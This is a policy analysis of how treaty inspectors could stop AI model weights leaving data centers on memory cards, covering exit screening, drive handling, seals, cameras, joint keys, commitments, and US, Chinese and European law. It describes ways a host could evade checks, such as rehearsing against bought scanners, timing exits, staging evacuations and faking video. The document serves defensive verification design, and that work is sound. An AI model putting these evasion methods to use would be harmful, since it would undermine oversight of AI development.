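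Inspectors might also have to wait to screen people at the server room. Under the chemical weapons rules, they would have to start at the gate and could move inside only when the host let them in, perhaps days later. A cooperative host could start the screening sooner by putting its own guards at the server room door and sending inspectors the video. At a declared site with resident inspectors, the server room checkpoint could stay in place all year.

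Both lines need a small number of doors. At the missile plants with permanent monitoring, anything large enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few designated gates and with advance notice. Monitors could use a fence and cameras with motion detectors to cover the rest of the perimeter. A data center could do the same for people by sending everyone through one or two exits and putting alarms on the others.

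### Shift changes, emergencies and medical devices

People leave at an uneven rate. Suppose 200 of the 500 go home in the same half hour, and each scan takes a minute. Screening all of them without a growing queue would take seven scanners, while screening a fifth would take two. When the queue gets long, the guards will want to let people through unscreened. If the share screened falls from 20% to 5%, the courier's risk of being caught falls from 10% to 2.5%. A courier who has watched the queue for a few days will know when the share is lowest.

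An agreement should therefore fix the share in advance and apply it at every hour. The host could stagger its shifts to make this bearable. It could also object to an hour-long queue by citing the chemical weapons rule against unreasonable delay.

In a fire, everyone has to get out at once. Nuclear facilities handle this by searching people at an assembly point outside the building. That would work here if the assembly point is inside the perimeter and has a roof, since people may have to wait there for an hour or more. Ambulances and fire crews should pass without delay. Inspectors could note who left in the ambulance and, if medical staff agree, ask the host to keep that person's bag and coat on site. A host could still exploit these arrangements by staging an emergency, so inspectors should report three evacuations during one inspection, though a single one may be chance.

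Personal emergencies are more common than fires. A parent whose child's school has just called should go to the front of the queue but still be scanned. If inspectors allow exceptions, they should count them, because a few unscreened exits a day may be enough for a courier.

Medical devices need their own rules. Hearing aids, insulin pumps, pacemakers and artificial limbs can set off a scanner, and some of them contain memory chips. Many glucose monitors send their readings to the wearer's phone, so a phone ban could endanger someone with diabetes unless the site provides an approved replacement. Makers of some devices advise against certain scanners, and a pregnant employee may reasonably refuse an X-ray even at a very low dose.

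Guards should never ask anyone to remove a medical device they need. A doctor whom both sides accept could examine the device on the first day and record its make and serial number. On later exits, a guard would only have to check in a private room that it is the same device. The host's doctor shouldn't issue exemptions alone, because the host could then exempt its courier.

### Could a one-in-ten chance deter anyone?

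A 10% chance of catching somebody sounds poor, but it might be enough to stop them from trying. Cankaya makes this argument for AI verification in general, using a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A "covert adversary" wants to cheat only if nobody finds out. Cheating doesn't pay for this adversary when:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

At a 10% chance of being caught, a host is deterred only if it would lose more than ten times what it would gain by cheating. A host that lets inspectors in fits this description quite well, because it is still in the agreement and presumably wants to stay there, since it could have turned the inspectors away.

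Since the host could delete the model instead, smuggling it only saves having to train it again. A host probably wouldn't accept a 10% risk of exposure to save a day of training, but it might well do so for a model that took six months to train and gives it a military advantage. A lone engineer would face prison instead of sanctions and might be easier to deter, though people about to do something reckless don't always calculate the odds.

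Cankaya's argument is stronger for checking the jobs that AI chips run, the problem it was designed for, than for catching someone with a memory card. The person with the card has to escape detection only once, while a cheater running a banned project might need thousands of jobs and has to escape detection in every one. If verifiers check a random 1% of all jobs, a project with 1,000 jobs has almost no chance of avoiding a check.

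A host can also practice getting cards past the scanner. Cankaya warns that attackers can secretly test their methods on replicas of the verification equipment and use only those that work reliably. Scanners are on general sale, so a host could buy the same model and try hiding places until it found one that didn't set off the alarm. A scanner that finds half the cards in an honest test might therefore find very few of those smuggled through the real exit.

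The argument is weakest when the host can explain an alarm away. Inspectors who find a memory card in an engineer's shoe have not yet proved anything about the host. The government might blame a rogue employee, and the company might say the engineer was taking home family photographs. If other governments accept only one find in five as proof, the chance of getting caught falls from 10% to 2%, and the penalty must then be 50 times the gain to deter smuggling.

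Cankaya recognizes that a technical anomaly doesn't by itself show whether cheating or a malfunction caused it, and that an agreement would collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation. The paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. It proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

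Inspectors could set a baseline for drives during a trial period at a declared site. If staff there forget a memory card in their pockets about once in every 1,000 exits, finding one card in a day would mean very little, but finding six would be hard to explain. Inspectors would have no such baseline at an undeclared site.

It would also help to make carrying an undeclared drive past the checkpoint a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, even if nobody can prove that the host broke the main rules. Undeclared storage media could be treated the same way. The host could then no longer defend itself by saying that a drive held only photographs, though it could still say that the employee acted alone. The penalty for a single memory card should therefore be modest, such as an interview and a search of the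 carrier's desk. This would frighten hosts less than sanctions, but governments would be more likely to apply it.

### After a search finds a drive

Neither side should open the drive on the spot. It might contain the host's trade secrets, somebody's medical records or malicious software. The guard, an inspector and the carrier should watch as it goes into a tamper-evident bag, and all three should sign a record of its serial number, the time and where it was found. The carrier should also be able to speak to an inspector alone, in case the drive was meant for the inspectors.

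The next step is a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that later proves nobody has changed the data. A machine has to read every byte to calculate it, so an inspector's machine could secretly keep a copy, and the host's machine could produce the fingerprint of a different file. Cankaya's system, which records the work of AI chips, addresses the same problem by having separate devices calculate the fingerprints and compare the results, while the host can check everything that leaves.

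For a found drive, each side could bring its own reader into a locked room with no network connection. Only the two readers' fingerprints of the data would leave the room, on paper. If they matched, both sides could trust the result, and the host could destroy the readers so that no copy survived. At 100 MB per second, each reading of a full 2 TB card would take 5.6 hours. The procedure should be done only once, because some drives clear deleted data whenever they have power.

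A slightly more complex fingerprint would let the host reveal part of the drive later without revealing the rest. The readers would divide 2 TB into two million blocks of 1 MB, calculate a fingerprint for each, then combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one was left. To prove later that a certain block was on the drive, the host would need to show only that block and about 21 fingerprints. Reviewers could look at a file of training settings, for example, without seeing the model weights.

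The drive then goes into a box that both sides seal. The IAEA has long experience with such seals and gives them features that are hard to counterfeit, so that nobody can replace a broken seal with a copy. Baker mentions that the agency checked 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020. A seal can show that somebody opened the box but can't prevent it. If the box stays in the host country, the host can always take it back by force. Storing it in a third country would be safer for the evidence, but a host would be reluctant to let its most valuable model leave the country, even in a sealed box.

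The parties should decide before any inspection who may open the box and on what grounds. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants under an AI agreement. That judge could also rule on drives. Reasonable grounds might include a gap in the storage logs that matches the size of the drive, or a carrier whose account changes between interviews. The judge should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that neither side can stall.

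Inspectors could have a found drive examined without reading its contents themselves. Cankaya proposes an isolated computer inside the host's facility that examines confidential data and gives only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. It could check whether the drive contains weights, checkpoints or logs from an undeclared training run above the limit. Establishing trust in such a computer would take years less if it already existed for other checks, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

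If the drive is encrypted and nobody provides the key, the process stops here. The agreement could treat the host's refusal to hand over a key as a procedural violation. That would be fair for a company drive, but much less fair for one belonging to an employee who had forgotten the password or had a legal right to stay silent. A dishonest host could arrange for every courier to be such an employee.

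Most drives that searches find will probably be harmless, and their owners should get them back quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids inspectors from keeping irrelevant material. An AI agreement should apply this rule to the fingerprint of a drive's data as well as to the drive, since an inspector who kept the fingerprint could use it to recognize an identical copy of the data elsewhere.

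## What could reduce the need to search people?

Inspectors can search fewer people if they know that nobody has attached a drive to a machine holding the weights, or that nobody could read a drive after it left the site. Inventories, seals, cameras, jointly held keys and advance commitments each provide part of that assurance. Nearly all of them must be in place before an inspection begins, so they help most at sites that inspectors already monitor.

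### An inventory that inspectors can test

A data center's ordinary list of drives becomes an inspection tool once inspectors hold a copy that the host can't change. The check could work as follows:

1. Every month, the host sends inspectors the serial number and slot of each drive, with its destruction records. If the list is sensitive, the host sends only a cryptographic commitment and reveals the list when an inspection starts.
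2. On the day of the inspection, the servers report the serial numbers of the drives now in the racks.
3. Inspectors open a random sample of slots to test that report.
4. The host explains every drive that is neither in a rack nor in the destruction records.

The third step matters because the report comes from the host's own software. But a sample is a weak test when few drives are missing. If ten of 100,000 drives were missing and the software hid this, inspectors would have to open about 20,600 slots for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty slot.

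American export controls mostly lack the first step, a current inventory. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not what is on site now. Only buyers in a special program for data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An AI agreement could impose a similar duty for drives.

Inspectors can't rely on labels alone, because labels can be moved. In the alleged server-smuggling scheme described earlier, the conspirators used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. They also propose randomly asking owners to ship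 a named chip to a nearby US embassy within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. For drives, inspectors could name a serial number at any time of year and give staff an hour to show that drive to a camera.

Some drives have to leave the facility, for example to go back to the manufacturer. Cankaya describes testing that a device is empty by filling it with random data and then demanding randomly chosen pieces of that data before a deadline. If the random data takes up all the space, there is no room for a model. The test takes hours for a solid-state drive, and Cankaya leaves open whether someone could hide data in spare flash memory that the test can't reach. The test also destroys whatever was on the drive, so inspectors would have to agree to it first.

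An inventory of storage media can't be used to detect a copy made on a memory card brought from home, and an item that appears to be missing may be a clerical error, as it was at Los Alamos.

### Seals and blocked ports

Anyone who wants to make an unregistered copy needs somewhere to plug in the card. Inspectors could close each storage rack with a panel and a numbered seal, photograph the seal, and put sealed plugs in any USB ports that staff don't need. The host would also disable those ports in software. When a technician had to open a rack, they would log the reason, and an inspector would watch the repair and resealing or a camera would record them. During an inspection, inspectors would compare the seals with the photographs and the log.

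Nuclear inspectors already work at this scale, with more than 23,000 IAEA seals at nuclear facilities, according to a figure quoted by Scher and colleagues. But data center staff would probably need to open their racks more often than nuclear staff open sealed equipment. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day, not counting failed drives, fans and cables.

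A broken seal doesn't show what someone did inside the rack, and an intact one doesn't prove that nobody opened it, because a capable state may be able to open a rack without leaving a trace. Cankaya doubts that anyone will solve this problem soon, if ever, and so treats seals as only one layer of defense. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

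Any engineer's workstation that can read the weights would need sealed ports too.

### Cameras where drives can connect

With most ports sealed, staff could attach drives in only a few places, such as a repair bench, a backup station and the desk where couriers load their drives. Cameras could cover all of these.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how to make such footage hard to fake, although their method is meant for checking chips. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate in its hardware that identifies its footage, and is in view of at least one other camera that would record any tampering. They worry that a host could replace the live video with an AI-generated one, so they would have auditors ask staff to do something unscripted during the session.

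UN inspectors in Iraq had remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands, where a forbidden test would have been hard to miss. A memory card is harder to catch on camera, because someone can insert it in a second and hide it with a hand. Cameras are therefore better at showing who was at a computer, and for how long, than what they plugged in. Inspectors could compare the footage with the computer's own record of connected devices. They would need an explanation if the computer recorded a connection while nobody was in the picture, or if an engineer spent four hours at a computer that recorded none.

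The main advantage of cameras over a search at the gate is that they can cover the days before an inspection is called. This works only if the host can't edit the footage, so the recorder would need its own seal or would have to send inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each hour of video as it is recorded.

### Keys that no single party holds

An encrypted drive is useless to a thief, but a host that holds the only key can read it anywhere. Splitting control of the key between the host and the inspectors would prevent the host from reading the drive alone.

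The technology exists for another purpose. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) is an industry standard for drives whose data several parties control together, such as a cloud company and its customer. The drive encrypts everything with an internal key, which becomes usable only when every party has enabled access by sending the drive its own secret access key. The drive holds these access keys only temporarily. If anyone removes or changes one of these conditions for access, the internal key is lost for good.

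The CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware project, has published a design called L.O.C.K. that builds this kind of control into the drive's hardware. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their storage products. The design is meant to withstand even a state that steals a drive and takes it apart, and no decrypted internal key remains once the power is off. The Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* describes a similar protection in a related standard, under which the drive never stores the keys.

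If reading a drive required keys from both the host and the inspectorate, the host couldn't read a drive it had taken from a rack and carried away. But drives have to be readable while the data center is working, so joint keys wouldn't stop an engineer from copying model weights onto a memory card.

Joint keys don't preserve evidence either, because a drive built to the L.O.C.K. design can still erase everything by destroying a separate key that the drive itself manages. But the drive reports whether it is in an erased state, so inspectors could at least count the drives that the host had wiped and not yet reused.

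The host would also depend on the inspectorate to restart its storage after a power cut. The agreement would need a neutral key holder or an automatic release, so that a diplomatic quarrel couldn't shut down a data center.

A more ambitious version would protect the copy as well. Harack and colleagues discuss tying an encrypted model to particular devices. If the weights stayed encrypted until they reached certain chips, a copy on a memory card would be useless anywhere else. This would do more than any other measure here to make a pocket drive harmless, but both sides would have to trust the chips. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

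### Records committed in advance

Cryptographic commitments can also protect records long before anyone finds a drive. Whenever the host saves a checkpoint or closes a log, it sends inspectors a fingerprint of the data and keeps the data itself. Inspectors can later pick a fingerprint and demand the matching record, which the host would enter into an isolated computer on site. If the record is missing or altered, the host fails the check. Cankaya gives this as one possible rule for an agreement, covering every checkpoint and the training data used between checkpoints.

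Commitments make deletion much less attractive because a missing log is itself a breach, whether someone shredded the drive or smuggled it out. Without them, a host can erase a declared run's log and deny that it ever contained anything incriminating.

The fingerprints take up almost no space, but the records they are computed from need a lot of storage. A 90-day run that saved a checkpoint every half hour would produce 4,320 checkpoints. Their fingerprints, at 32 bytes each, would total 138 kilobytes. The checkpoints themselves, at 12 TB each for a trillion-parameter model, would total about 52,000 TB. Keeping only one a day would still take about 1,100 TB, so the agreement would have to specify which checkpoints the host must keep and for how long.

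A host could also commit to false records. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning short segments of training in a data center that both sides trust, to check whether one checkpoint leads to the next. They would also have each run start from random weights that a verifier can reproduce, so that the host couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. They are unsure how well these tests would work against a host determined to cheat.

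None of this helps with a run that the host never declared, because there is no fingerprint to check. Cankaya proposes that devices on the network cables do the fingerprinting instead of the host. They would fingerprint everything that passed through them, whether or not the host had declared it. This is harder for training than for running a finished model, because chips exchange far more data during training.

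The registry of chip use described earlier might also expose an undeclared run. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the totals may not match even for an honest host, since training often repeats calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times the level at which the 2025 draft treaty bans training outright, so a forbidden run could be mistaken for repeated calculations.

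Commitments reduce the need to search for people removing evidence, but not for people removing weights, because a commitment does not stop anyone from walking out with a copy of the model.

### What the MIRI paper assumes about people

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assumes that each group of AI servers can communicate with the outside only through a monitored cable. A memory card in a USB port would bypass that cable, so the paper also assumes continuous monitoring of who enters or leaves the data center, which devices they touch inside, and the outer perimeter. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds, but would send the verifiers only an alarm. Inspectors would make occasional random checks of the seals and simple optical parts.

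If this monitoring worked, it would replace most searches at the exit, because inspectors would know that nobody had connected anything to a machine with the weights on it.

This assumption matters because suppressing radio leaks would achieve very little if the monitoring of people failed. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden channels such as radio leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a 0.5 TB model would take about 127 years to send out. A person carrying out a full 2 TB card each day would average 185 megabits per second, which is 185,000 times as fast.

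The paper doesn't explain how to record which devices people touch. Cankaya presents the physical-security assumptions as assertions based on research and conversations with experts, invites corrections, and calls the section on threats underdeveloped.

The host may mind the intrusion more than the expense. Cankaya expects the whole verification system to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the chip price given earlier, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so these limits come to about $310 million and $31 million. These figures are targets rather than estimates, and the paper gives no separate figure for cameras and guards. The host would also have to let another government's sensors into its server halls, possibly with guards of various nationalities, and wait for someone to watch each repair. In return,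 it could insist on inspection teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch each other.

This could greatly reduce the number of searches. If 500 people work at a site and a different pair of technicians opens each of five racks a day, inspectors could screen those ten people thoroughly and let the other 490 leave without that screening, provided that the workstations were sealed too. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping ordinary computing and sensitive military work out of AI data centers, which would leave fewer people on site with no connection to AI.

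### Monitored sites and secret ones

A government planning a forbidden run would have good reason to avoid a site with all this equipment. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear program. The agency later began to use a broad range of information about each state. Inspectors who spent all their effort on declared data centers could similarly miss a run at a secret one.

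At an undeclared site, they would have to start almost from nothing:

| Measure | Site under continuous monitoring | Undeclared site, first day inside |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Last month's list to compare with the racks | No earlier list, though suppliers may know how many drives they sold |
| Seals and port plugs | A record of every opening | Protection from that day on |
| Cameras | Footage from before the call | Only the host's own footage, if it exists |
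| Joint keys | Removed drives are unreadable | The host holds every key |
| Commitments | A missing record is a breach | Nothing to compare |
| Screening at the exit | People who worked on open equipment | Everyone |

Rough figures can still help. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who expects a very large number of chips learns something from a building too small to hold them. If a supplier had delivered 5,000 drives and the racks held 3,000, the host would have to account for the other 2,000.

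Under the chemical weapons timetable, inspectors may also have to wait 72 hours at the perimeter before they can go inside. Screening people would be most valuable during this wait, because inspectors can't yet seal a rack or install a camera indoors and could stop a memory card only at the exits.

Once inside, inspectors should seal the racks and ports first, because that stops new copies. Memory cards that somebody filled earlier could still be in a desk drawer, so inspectors would have to keep screening everyone until they had searched the offices, lockers and cars within the perimeter. After that, they could limit the screening to people who had been near open equipment.

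## Would host governments, companies and staff accept it?

No government or leading AI company appears to have said publicly whether it would let treaty inspectors screen people leaving a data center. Predictions have to be based on the laws that bind them, the rules they accepted for chemical plants, and how companies already treat their own staff. On this evidence, many hosts could probably accept scanning by their own guards under rules written in advance, but few would let foreign inspectors search an employee's pockets.

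### What governments accepted for chemical plants

Paragraph 41 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex requires the accused state to allow the greatest degree of access, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" regarding property rights, searches and seizures. The state may also protect its national security, but it may not use these provisions to conceal a violation.

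Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. If an AI agreement had the same rule and the constitution protected an engineer from a search, the state might offer camera footage showing that the engineer never went near a machine holding the weights. It might also ask the engineer to go home in clothes the site provides.

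Paragraph 45 requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods that still let them do their job effectively and on time. It helps inspectors by letting them decide when to go further. But if they began with a log of departures and brought in a scanner the next day, a courier carrying storage media would leave on the first day. An AI agreement should therefore specify which method inspectors use first.

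Some other rules would need rewriting too. Paragraph 48 lets the host cover computers and log them off to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but at a data center the computers hold most of the evidence.

Governments have made these limits hard to change. The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, but that procedure excludes Part X. Changing Part X therefore requires a full amendment, which a single negative vote can block. Governments would probably be just as careful when negotiating an AI version.

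### When an American company says no

American law lets the owner of a private site refuse consent to a challenge inspection, a right the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does not mention. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would host such an inspection. Its *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives the company four hours from receiving the notice to decide whether to consent. Under the U.S. Code, the company may refuse "for any reason or no reason".

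The government must then ask a judge for a criminal search warrant. This requires probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely a search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must list the areas, documents, data and computers that inspectors may examine. The legal standard is highest for inspections based on the most serious suspicions. A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, which the government can get by showing that it followed the treaty's selection rules.

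The judge would see the accusing state's reasons. *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) predicted that these would rarely include enough specific evidence for a warrant. An accuser relying on spies or satellites may also prefer to withhold its best evidence. Hersey and Ventura were analyzing an early version of the law, and no challenge inspection has ever tested their prediction. But they were right that a treaty can't override the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court had made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). If a judge refused the warrant and the United States obeyed the ruling, it could appear to be breaking the treaty.

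The president can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives states no right to do so. But anyone who willfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law.

Under the statute, inspections may not include people leaving the site unless the convention requires it, which it does not. Research data is on the same list of exclusions. An AI law copied from this one would bar inspectors from searching engineers' pockets or many of their files, unless the AI agreement expressly required access to them.

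The treaty's latest deadlines allow up to 120 hours between the notice to the government and the inspectors' access to the site. That is probably long enough to get a warrant for the building. Exit screening has to start much sooner, so its legal basis must be in place before anyone makes an accusation.

### Who could search an American employee?

The Fourth Amendment would probably still apply if the company's own guards did the searches. It generally restricts the government and not private employers, so a company can run its own exit checks with few constitutional problems. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to railroads that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules. A guard who scans staff because a treaty requires it would probably count as acting for the government, even if the guard did the same scans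 for the company before the treaty.

By the logic of *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), a warrant for a data center would not be enough to search all 500 people inside either. Police in that case had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, and also searched the customers. The Supreme Court ruled that being in the tavern was not a good enough reason to search them.

The most promising legal route is an exception for searches whose main purpose is not ordinary law enforcement. Courts have used it to allow airport screening without suspicion of any particular passenger, and in 2006 a federal appeals court upheld random bag checks in the New York subway. The exception also covered the drug tests in *Skinner*. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks at which police looked for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary law enforcement.

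Exit screening at a data center has something in common with both. Its purpose would be to check whether a country is keeping an international agreement, but it would also look for evidence at a site accused of a violation, and Congress would probably make the violation a crime. Courts would be more likely to uphold the law if it required guards to screen everyone or a random sample, start with a scanner, and give people notice, and if it barred prosecutors from using what the guards found against the person carrying it. Barring that use would weaken the deterrent for an engineer acting alone, though the host could still face consequences for the violation.

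Employees could also agree to searches as a condition of their job. But the chemical weapons law in the U.S. Code forbids the government to make anyone give up a constitutional right in return for a federal contract or benefit. If Congress copied that rule, the government could not require AI companies to accept inspections without a warrant in return for federal contracts.

Congressional testimony in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* raises a further objection to searches by the inspectors themselves. It argues that only properly appointed American officials can exercise federal authority, so the treaty's inspectors can't initiate searches. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* addresses this by requiring the US National Authority, the government office responsible for the treaty, to authorize every inspection. Similarly, an American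 officer at a data center exit could decide whom to search while inspectors watched.

In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow (1988) concluded that some verification measures would need a warrant and that the United States could not carry out others at all. Scanning by American guards under a carefully written law would probably be allowed without a warrant, but hand searches of everyone by foreign inspectors could well be ruled out entirely. Reading a drive's contents is a separate matter, since *Riley v. California* (2014) generally requires a warrant to search a phone, even after an arrest.

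### State secrets in China

China's courts would probably be less of an obstacle than its secrecy laws. For *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues (1993) sent questionnaires to legal scholars in 18 countries. The study reported that in China treaties prevail over ordinary laws, courts can't review the decision to join a treaty, and officials don't normally need a warrant for an administrative inspection. The study is old and concerned a draft of the convention, so it is only a rough guide to Chinese law today.

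Article 37 of China's constitution forbids unlawful searches of people, and the criminal code punishes them. Under China's 2009 regulations on security guards, guards may check passes and record what goes in and out, but may not search anyone's body. They may run security checks at places such as airports and stations. A Chinese data center would therefore probably need police officers, or a new rule, for anything beyond a scanner.

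The harder problem is what happens to a drive after a search finds it. China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology and forbids taking secret material abroad without approval. Its 2021 Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as either, but a cautious company would ask for approval first.

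The Chinese government can give all these approvals, so the laws would not stop it from accepting an agreement. But the laws would give it several ways to stop an inspection later, for example by declaring a drive secret an hour after the guards found it. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the host to seal a drive and keep it available whatever its classification. The United States would want the same protection for its own military secrets, so the two governments might agree on this rule.

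### Europe's conditions

European law allows searches without individual suspicion but demands clear limits on them. In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British law that let police stop and search people without suspicion, because it gave officers too much discretion and didn't protect people enough against abuse. A rule to scan every fifth person at a named gate, chosen by a random draw, leaves officers much less discretion.

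Commercial buildings have weaker protection against searches than people do. Tanzman and colleagues found that most countries treat inspections of businesses as administrative, usually without requiring a judge's warrant, and that companies generally lack the rights reserved for humans. European governments may therefore find it easier to let inspectors into the server hall than to let them search the people leaving it.

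Each European Union member state has its own state-secrets law. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. That article limits duties under the EU's treaties, so it would not automatically excuse a government from a separate AI agreement. Data protection law would also apply to scanner images linked to a name and to private files on a confiscated phone.

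### What companies would be afraid of losing

AI companies can hardly object to scanning staff on principle, since some data centers already use full-body metal detection. But a drive found by a company's own guard stays with the company, while under an agreement it could end up in a box that a rival government wants to open. Companies would therefore probably resist the rules for handling a drive after it is found more than the scanning itself.

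Chemical companies had similar fears, and the United States responded with unusually tough rules. A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile bars OPCW inspectors from revealing confidential information to unauthorized people during their employment and for five years afterward. Five years is a long time in AI, where today's most valuable secret may be common knowledge within two. But such a rule would not stop an inspector who is willing to break it.

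An American company can also sue its own government if inspectors take its trade secrets. It must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then makes an initial case, the government has to disprove it. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the secret was and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The second factor would be hard to apply to AI, because competitors often reach similar results within months without stealing anything.

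If the government has to pay, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. A foreign government that did so faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president can waive them. The U.S. Code also requires an annual report to Congress on possible industrial espionage by inspectors and on companies' claims of lost trade secrets.

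These penalties would deter an inspector who hoped to sell a chemical recipe, but they might not deter a state that could get a leading AI model. No payment would take away the other side's ability to run the model. The sealed box and neutral judge described earlier would protect companies better, because they make it harder to copy the drive unnoticed.

Companies would also have reasons to accept the checks. An exit check that finds a courier working for an inspector would also find one working for a thief, and a falsely accused company would want to clear its name quickly. But the company would have to bear the disruption. BIS requires inspected chemical plants to report what an inspection cost them, including any shutdown, but doesn't promise to reimburse them.

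### Pay, privacy and the works council

For staff, exit searches are partly a question of pay. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), workers at Amazon warehouses in Nevada said they spent about 25 minutes a day waiting for and going through theft checks after their shifts. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal law did not require their employer to pay for that time, because the checks were neither the work they had been hired to do nor an essential part of it.

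California's highest court took the opposite view under state law in *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020). Apple's store employees had to let a manager or guard search their bags and check their personal Apple devices before leaving. They estimated that this usually took 5 to 20 minutes, and sometimes as long as 45. The court ruled that Apple had to pay them because they were under the company's control while they waited. Apple later agreed to settle for $29.9 million. In 2024 the same court required pay for the time workers at a solar power site spent waiting in their own cars for an exit check.

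Apple's policy was close to a check for storage media, since employees carried a card listing their devices, which the person at the door could compare with the devices they had with them. A large technology company was thus willing to impose such checks for years, although employees sued over them.

An agreement should require hosts to pay staff for the time they spend waiting to be screened. If 500 people each waited ten minutes a day, this would cost about $8,300 a day at $100 an hour, or $29,000 over an 84-hour inspection, which is less than the price of one H100 chip. Salaried engineers might get no extra pay for the wait under ordinary rules, but they would be more likely to cooperate if they were paid for it along with the technicians and cleaners.

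In much of Europe, employees also have a say through elected works councils. In Germany, employers must decide jointly with the council on rules of conduct at work and on technical devices that monitor staff. In 2014, Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld an agreement between an employer and its works council that allowed random checks of workers leaving a warehouse. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation board decides, which could take far longer than an inspection. The council's right applies only where legislation hasn't already settled the matter, so a German law implementing the treaty could fix the main rules and leave details such as the waiting area to the employer and council.

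French law gives employees more protection. In 2009 France's highest court for civil cases ruled that, except in special circumstances, an employer may open an employee's bag only with the employee's consent, and only after telling them that they can refuse or ask for a witness. A challenge inspection might count as a special circumstance, but the government would be wise to write that into law first.

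Some American states also limit how companies monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question in the draft SL5 Standard, naming one law in Illinois and two in California:

- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and consent before a company collects fingerprints or scans of a face or hand. Each violation can cost $1,000, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.
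- The California Privacy Rights Act requires companies to tell employees what data they collect and to collect no more than they reasonably need.
- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act mainly regulates background reports, so it affects who gets the job more than what happens at the exit.

An ordinary metal detector records no biometric data, but a gate that recognizes faces does. Using such a gate on 500 people in Illinois without their written consent could cost the operator up to $2.5 million. The simplest solution is to use badges instead.

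Congress could override these state laws to carry out a treaty, but it would have to say so clearly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a woman prosecuted under the chemical weapons law for putting chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover. The Court ruled that Congress had not made it clear that the law covered ordinary local crimes.

### Searching the inspectors

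A host that lets inspectors near its servers will want to know that they aren't taking model weights out of the facility. Chemical weapons inspectors, however, have the personal inviolability of diplomats under Part II of the Verification Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the host may not arrest or detain them, and in practice can't search them without their agreement. The same protection covers their papers, and in most cases their samples and approved equipment. Without it, guards could take back evidence by force, as they did in Iraq in 1991.

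The host has some safeguards. It can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW first proposes them, but not after it learns they are on their way. Its officials can escort the team everywhere and check that the equipment entering and leaving the country is what the OPCW approved.

According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, inspectors' equipment arrives in sealed bags, and a British technical adviser compares it with the approved list. Before the inspectors leave, officials make sure that their hard drives are erased and that they take no documents without the company's full consent. Since hosts already check what inspectors take away, and inspectors tolerate it, extending the practice to AI facilities would be a smaller step than it might seem.

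However, these checks cover equipment such as an inspector's laptop, but not items hidden in an inspector's clothing. An AI agreement that copied the chemical rules could also protect a stolen model if an inspector carried it out on a drive that counted as a sample. The accusing state may also send an observer, who has the same personal protection as the inspectors but not the protection for samples and equipment. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report will mention the refusal.

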